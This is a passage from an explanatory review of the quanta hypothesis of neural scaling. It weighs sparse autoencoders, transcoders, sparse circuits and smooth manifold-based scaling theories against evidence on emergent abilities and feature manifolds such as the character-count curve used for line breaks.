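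They also found that the unstable latents of different dictionaries occupy much the same region of activation space, though the dictionaries seem to divide it along different axes. This overlap makes the disagreement less worrying for someone who wants to know what information a model holds, but it is little help in counting quanta, because a region with no preferred axes has no unique set of units to count. Some of these regions may contain feature manifolds, which a dictionary can cover only with many latents.

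Sparse autoencoders can be useful even if researchers choose a dictionary for convenience rather than discover a canonical list of features. Leask and colleagues suggest trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, and Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as one useful way to divide up the activations. Gordon and colleagues found latents that matched about half of their token clusters, which suggests that many latents reflect something real.

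### The cost of a complete list

Even if someone solved these problems and built a tool that recovers true units, it might not recover all of them. Michaud argued in his January 2026 essay, *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*, that this depends on what networks gain as they grow. He describes the aim as extracting the disentangled model from the real one. If scaling only adds ever rarer units, full extraction is hardest, and tools that learn from examples will miss what is new in a larger model because they will hardly ever come across it. If scaling instead adds mechanisms that are common but hard to learn, extraction is easier because ordinary text will keep activating them.

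The simple model from 2023 gives an idea of how bad the first case could be. The reducible loss is proportional to n^−α, so halving it takes 2^(1/α) times as many quanta. With the Pythia exponent of 0.083, that is about 4,200 times as many. All but one in 4,200 of the larger network's quanta would then be absent from the smaller one. The millionth quantum would have a use frequency of

p = 1,000,000^−1.083 / ζ(1.083) ≈ 1 / 40,000,000

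so it would help on about one token in 40 million. Even a perfect catalogue of the million most common quanta would leave out the ones needed for about 30 percent of tokens.

DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which estimated the irreducible loss separately, put the exponent for model size higher, at 0.34. With that exponent, halving the reducible loss takes only about 8 times as many quanta. The millionth quantum would be even rarer, at about one token in 390 million, but the first million would together cover more than 99 percent of tokens. These figures for the quanta are calculated from the simple model's assumptions, not measured. They mainly show how sensitive the results are to an exponent that nobody knows well.

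Based on their experience with Claude, Templeton and colleagues expect present methods to need a dictionary with about a billion working latents, and training data in proportion, to extract a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. If the same rule held for quanta, finding the millionth one at α = 0.083 would take about 40 million working latents, more than three times as many as their largest dictionary had. But they point out that a dictionary can capture a concept without a dedicated latent. For example, latents for large cities that are not capitals and for places in New York state would together identify New York City.

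We can't yet tell which of Michaud's two cases is closer to the truth. The evidence from chemical elements doesn't settle this, because the dictionary grew while the model stayed the same. In the toy experiments by Minniti and colleagues, what networks learned next depended on difficulty as well as frequency, so the easier case is at least possible.

### Other routes to sparse units

Some researchers have recently looked for sparse units of computation using transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict a feedforward layer's output from that layer's input. Researchers can trace how transcoder latents affect each other and draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the model arrived at a particular prediction.

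Going from explanations of single predictions to a general account has proved difficult. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider interference weights a central issue in building one. These are connections between features that arise only because the features share dimensions. The general account is the one that matters for quanta, because a network reuses each quantum on many different tokens.

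By 2026, sparse autoencoders were still a standard tool, but their advantage over plain neurons was in doubt. Marks and colleagues had needed far more neurons than latents to account for subject-verb agreement. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this gap to earlier studies' use of feedforward layer outputs, where the neurons' signals have already mixed. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations in Llama 3.1 8B, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. A better estimate of each neuron's influence closed the rest of the gap, and about 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour on the task almost perfectly.

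Neurons are already part of the model, so using them avoids having to train a dictionary and the errors it would introduce. But finding a small circuit for one task does not show that its neurons serve only that task. The 200 neurons may also contribute to many other skills, as we would expect under the superposition hypothesis.

A more radical option is to train a network that is sparse from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with models of Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, so the network is less likely to spread a concept over many neurons. On 20 simple tasks, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same loss. To close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, one model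 uses two neurons and one attention head. The first neuron detects an opening quotation mark, the second registers whether it is single or double, and the attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

These circuits are closer to modules than most SAE latents are. Removing everything else in the network leaves the skill intact, and removing the circuit destroys it. But such sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. They report only preliminary success in using sparse models to explain ordinary ones.

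A sparse model might also solve a task differently from an ordinary one, in which case we would learn little from its circuits about the models people use. Gao and colleagues ran a small test of this with a circuit that measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. They predicted that long lists would dilute the average and cause mistakes. Both the sparse model and ordinary models of similar ability made those mistakes.

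## What remains to be found if networks learn smoothly?

If networks learn smoothly, they may still contain mechanisms that people can understand, but perhaps not indivisible, countable units. The best-known smooth account of scaling, *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020), came three years before the quantization model. It derives the power law from the way a flexible model fits a curved function with many small straight pieces.

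### Finer and finer resolution

An input may consist of thousands of numbers, but only some of its properties matter for the prediction. Sharma and Kaplan assume that these properties vary along a surface of much lower dimension, the data manifold, and that the right prediction changes smoothly across it. A network divides the manifold into small regions and fits a simple function in each. A bigger network can use smaller regions.

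Suppose the manifold is a cube with d dimensions, and the network cuts it into smaller cubes with sides of length s. There are then N = s^−d small cubes, and the number of parameters grows in proportion. If the network fits a linear function in each cube, its error is proportional to s², because it misses only the curvature. The loss above the irreducible minimum is proportional to the square of the error, so

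L ∝ s⁴ = N^(−4/d)

and the scaling exponent α is 4/d. Halving s cuts this loss by a factor of 16 but takes 2^d times as many parameters. When d is large, even an enormous increase in size improves the resolution only a little, which would explain why scaling laws hold over so many orders of magnitude. The derivation needs no list of skills. A bigger network is simply more accurate everywhere, and no part of it has to mean anything on its own.

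To test the formula, Sharma and Kaplan trained networks to imitate randomly generated networks with 2 to 19 inputs. They estimated d separately from the distances between activation vectors, and the exponents were close to 4/d. The formula fit language models less well. The exponent for GPT-type models, about 0.076, corresponds to 53 dimensions, but they measured at least 90 in a small GPT-2 model. The theory allows this because 4/d is a lower bound on the exponent, and networks can learn functions with special structure faster. Within a single passage of 1,024 tokens they found only about 7 dimensions, so a single value of d may not describe the manifold of language well.

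In his January 2026 essay, Michaud raises the worry, against his own theory, that a network that learns this way might have no clean mechanisms. Sharma and Kaplan don't draw that conclusion. They mention circuits only to say that it would be interesting to understand how circuits relate to the data manifold.

One of the 2020 experiments suggests that a network can learn smoothly and still have separate parts. Networks learned to imitate the sum of two functions, one with three inputs and the other with six different inputs. The scaling exponent matched the six-input function alone, not a function of all nine inputs, as we would expect if the networks handled the two functions separately. Sharma and Kaplan inferred this separation from the exponent and did not look inside the networks.

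### Do abilities arrive in jumps?

The two accounts disagree most clearly about whether learning is discrete. Loss on individual tokens doesn't settle this, since most of the Pythia curves improve at several sizes. Benchmarks show clearer jumps, with some abilities missing in small models and appearing suddenly in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) traces many of these jumps to the choice of metric. Suppose an answer has five tokens, and accuracy per token rises steadily from 50 to 70 to 90 percent as models grow. The share of completely correct answers then rises from 3 to 17 to 59 percent. Such jumps often disappear with a metric that gives partial credit.

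This objection weakens the evidence from benchmarks more than the evidence from loss. Loss is continuous, and the formation of induction heads is still visible in it. But whether an improvement looks sudden also depends on what researchers vary. According to *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), tasks that show a breakthrough across finished models of different sizes can improve gradually over the training of a single model.

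Results also depend on a training run's random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and often the order of its data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained many networks on tasks such as addition and tested them on longer inputs than they had seen in training. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that did well and one that did poorly. Performance rose smoothly with size for some seeds and jumped for others.

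Neither account fully predicts this result. Two distinct groups make sense if each network either has a skill or lacks it, and the smooth theory gives no reason to expect them. But in the quantization model, networks learn quanta in a fixed order, so two networks of the same size trained on the same data should have the same skills.

Language models show similar randomness. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared ten training runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Abilities emerged sharply but at random, when a model learned the attention patterns that the task depends on. For his 2026 essay, Michaud compared several seeds of Pythia-160M and found that many apparent jumps blurred while some survived. A jump that blurs may have been noise, or it may be a real step that different runs take at different times.

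Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, searched for steps that the average loss hides. Their method, POLCA, breaks down each change in loss by the direction in which training moved the parameters, then groups examples whose loss changed in similar ways. In both arithmetic and English text, they found groups that matched recognisable breakthroughs, even where the overall loss was smooth. The quantization model predicts such hidden breakthroughs, but finding some doesn't show that a model learns everything in steps.

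Defenders of the quantization model can explain the remaining smooth curves by saying that those tokens are polygenic. This may well be true, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, because sharp drops support it and gradual declines no longer count against it. A real test would require counting the quanta behind a token without using its loss curve, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

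### Counting characters on a curve

Another approach is to look inside one supposed quantum. One of the gradient clusters from 2023 contained predictions of line breaks in text of limited width. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) explains how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku makes these predictions. The task is easy for a person, who can see the margin, but a model receives only a sequence of tokens, without their lengths.

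The model first counts the characters since the last line break. Several attention heads in the first two layers each contribute a rough estimate, based on the number of tokens and their lengths. Together they represent the count as a point on a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 percent of the variation along it. This curve is a feature manifold, a feature whose values lie on a curve or surface in several dimensions instead of along one line. Representing 150 distinguishable counts on a straight line would require some very large activations, but the curve keeps neighbouring counts apart while the activations stay about the same size.

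The model also represents the width of earlier lines as a position along a curve. Certain attention heads rotate this curve and the character-count curve relative to each other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads therefore respond when the line is almost full. Each head is most sensitive at a different distance from the margin, and together they give a precise estimate of the characters remaining. Late in the network, the model combines this estimate with the length of the predicted next word. The two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

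Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the model. Deleting the six dimensions of the character count worsened predictions of line breaks much more than other predictions. By swapping in the activations for a different count, they could change whether the model broke the line. They also created a kind of visual illusion by inserting the characters @@, which mark positions in records of code changes, into ordinary prose. These characters diverted the attention of the counting heads and disrupted the line break.

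A dictionary of sparse features divides the curve into pieces. Ten features cover the character counts. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55, and usually two are active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues regard the curve and the ten features as two descriptions of the same thing. They think the features make the computation look needlessly complicated, which they call a "complexity tax". But they could hardly have found the curve without the features. Their earlier attempts failed because they didn't know which quantities to look for.

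*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), from researchers at T-Tech, found the same curve in openly available models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. Three or four dimensions were usually enough to describe it, and the layers where it was clearest came later than in Claude. These results are correlational, so they support the existence of the curve more than the account of how models use it.

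GPT-2 models predicted at most 20 percent of line breaks correctly, while Pythia improved from 36 percent at 160 million parameters to 64 percent at 410 million. The smaller Pythia model probably had the character count already, because a linear formula could extract it from both models about equally well. The jump in accuracy, which looks like the arrival of a quantum, may have come from the larger model getting better at using the count or at some other part of the task.

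So it is hard to say whether predicting line breaks is one quantum, many or none. It looked like a single skill when Michaud and colleagues clustered the tokens, but the computation has several parts, and one of them, guessing the next word, contributes to almost every other prediction. The parts also seem divisible. The second layer refines the first layer's count, and each additional head makes the estimate of the remaining space more precise, so a network could plausibly improve gradually. Gurnee and colleagues studied a finished model, so their work doesn't show how Claude learned the skill, but they explained the mechanism in detail without first dividing it into quanta.

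Calendars raise a similar problem. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months in another. Changing the position on the circle could change how Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answered questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. The circle represents seven separate days, but the models compute with it as a whole, so a list of units could count it as seven features or as one.

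### Separate tasks, each learned smoothly

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) combines the two accounts in a single model of the data. The model treats all possible inputs as points on a grid with many dimensions. Two neighbouring points are linked if the same function gives the right answer for both, and the links are assumed to be random. Linked points form clusters, and each cluster is a task with its own smooth function. Percolation theory describes how large these clusters become.

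If links are common enough, one giant cluster dominates, and learning means approximating one smooth function, as Sharma and Kaplan proposed. At the critical point where the giant cluster first appears, cluster sizes follow a power law, and Brill identifies the clusters with quanta. Below that point the very largest clusters are missing, but Brill expects similar scaling. Brill thinks language may fall below the critical point because language models handle so many different tasks.

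In this model, however, a network learns each quantum gradually, so the tasks can be discrete even if learning is smooth. If the network uses n units of capacity on a cluster with d dimensions, the loss on that cluster falls as n^(−c/d), where c is typically 4 for networks that fit piecewise linear functions. When c/d is much larger than α, the network learns each cluster quickly, and the total loss depends mainly on how many clusters it has learned. When c/d is much smaller than α, the network keeps improving on the largest clusters, and the total loss follows the smooth law.

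There is little direct evidence for this picture. Brill tested it on simulated clusters with a simple statistical method, not with neural networks or text. Brill's model gives α = 1 for data with many dimensions, far above the exponent of about 0.35 measured for language models. The two exponents may not be comparable, because nobody knows how a network's parameters translate into Brill's units of capacity. The clusters are also properties of the data, like the modes of Gordon and colleagues, so a network need not have a separate module for each.

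### When a dictionary meets a curve

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) applied Brill's mathematics to sparse autoencoders. A feature that is either on or off needs only one latent, but a feature manifold can use many, because with more latents, each one covers a shorter stretch of the curve and the loss falls a little further. A larger dictionary might therefore use most of its latents on common manifolds and miss rare features.

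Suppose that feature i has the frequency p_i ∝ i^−(1+α), and that the loss on it falls as n_i^−β, where n_i is its number of latents. In the best allocation, one more latent would be equally valuable for every feature that has any, which gives n_i ∝ p_i^(1/(1+β)). If the dictionary has N latents in total, the number F of features with at least one latent grows as

F ∝ N if α < β

F ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α)) if β < α

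With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 1.05/1.5 = 0.7. Ten times as many latents then yield about five times as many features (10^0.7), and a thousand times as many latents yield only about 126 times as many. A single manifold can be enough to keep the number of features found far below the number of latents. In a simulation with one manifold, where all the other features were simply on or off, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

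The real values of α and β are unknown. A β of about 0.05 comes from experiments with hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. Michaud and colleagues suggest an α of 0.5 to 0.7, based on how quickly activation frequencies fall with rank in dictionaries for Google's Gemma models. But by their formula the slope should be −(1+α), so the slopes they measured, −0.57 and −0.74, would make α negative and put the dictionaries in the harmless case. As an alternative, they take α from the scaling exponents of language models, 0.07 to 0.34, on the speculative assumption that features are quanta. With α = 0.07, ten times as many latents would find about 9.6 times as many features, so very few latents would be wasted.

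Michaud and colleagues have other reasons to doubt that real dictionaries waste latents on this scale. Their hollow spheres contain only points at the same distance from the centre, but real features also vary in strength. When they allowed the distance to vary, extra latents stopped improving the dictionaries at about two per dimension. If a dictionary did divide a curve very finely, many of its latents would point in almost the same direction, and they did not find large numbers of such latents in the Gemma dictionaries. The line-break case also supports their doubts, since Anthropic's dictionaries of different sizes divided the character counts in much the same way. They were less sure about curves that ripple through many dimensions, such as the character-count curve.

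Curvature can limit how much a larger dictionary helps, even if no latents are wasted. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) analysed 844 sparse autoencoders covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. Where the activations were more curved, larger dictionaries reduced the reconstruction error more slowly. In the larger model, curvature alone accounted for 93 percent of the variation between layers in how much a larger dictionary helped. Curvature also predicted results for held-out blocks of layers better than depth did.

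Dimension and curvature are correlated in real models, so Zaher and colleagues varied them independently in 150 artificial manifolds. Dimension mainly affected how fast the error fell as dictionaries grew, and curvature mainly affected how much error remained at the largest size. A sum of a few fixed directions is flat, so it can only approximate a curved surface. Some of what dictionaries miss may therefore be the shape of features they have already found, rather than rare features still to be discovered. It is less certain that some error would remain however large the dictionary, because only six of the Gemma layers had enough dictionary sizes to estimate such a limit. The study also measured error rather than the number of features found, so its results don't show how many latents are wasted on manifolds.

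### A weaker hypothesis

Allowing quanta to improve gradually makes the theory more realistic but even harder to test. In his January 2026 essay, Michaud admits that no clean experiment could falsify the original hypothesis, and he proposes a "weak quanta hypothesis". The claim worth keeping for interpretability is that a network uses only a few of its mechanisms on any one input. Researchers could test this without loss curves. If they applied parameter decomposition to increasingly large models and found that each token required a growing share of the components, that would be evidence against even the weak hypothesis.
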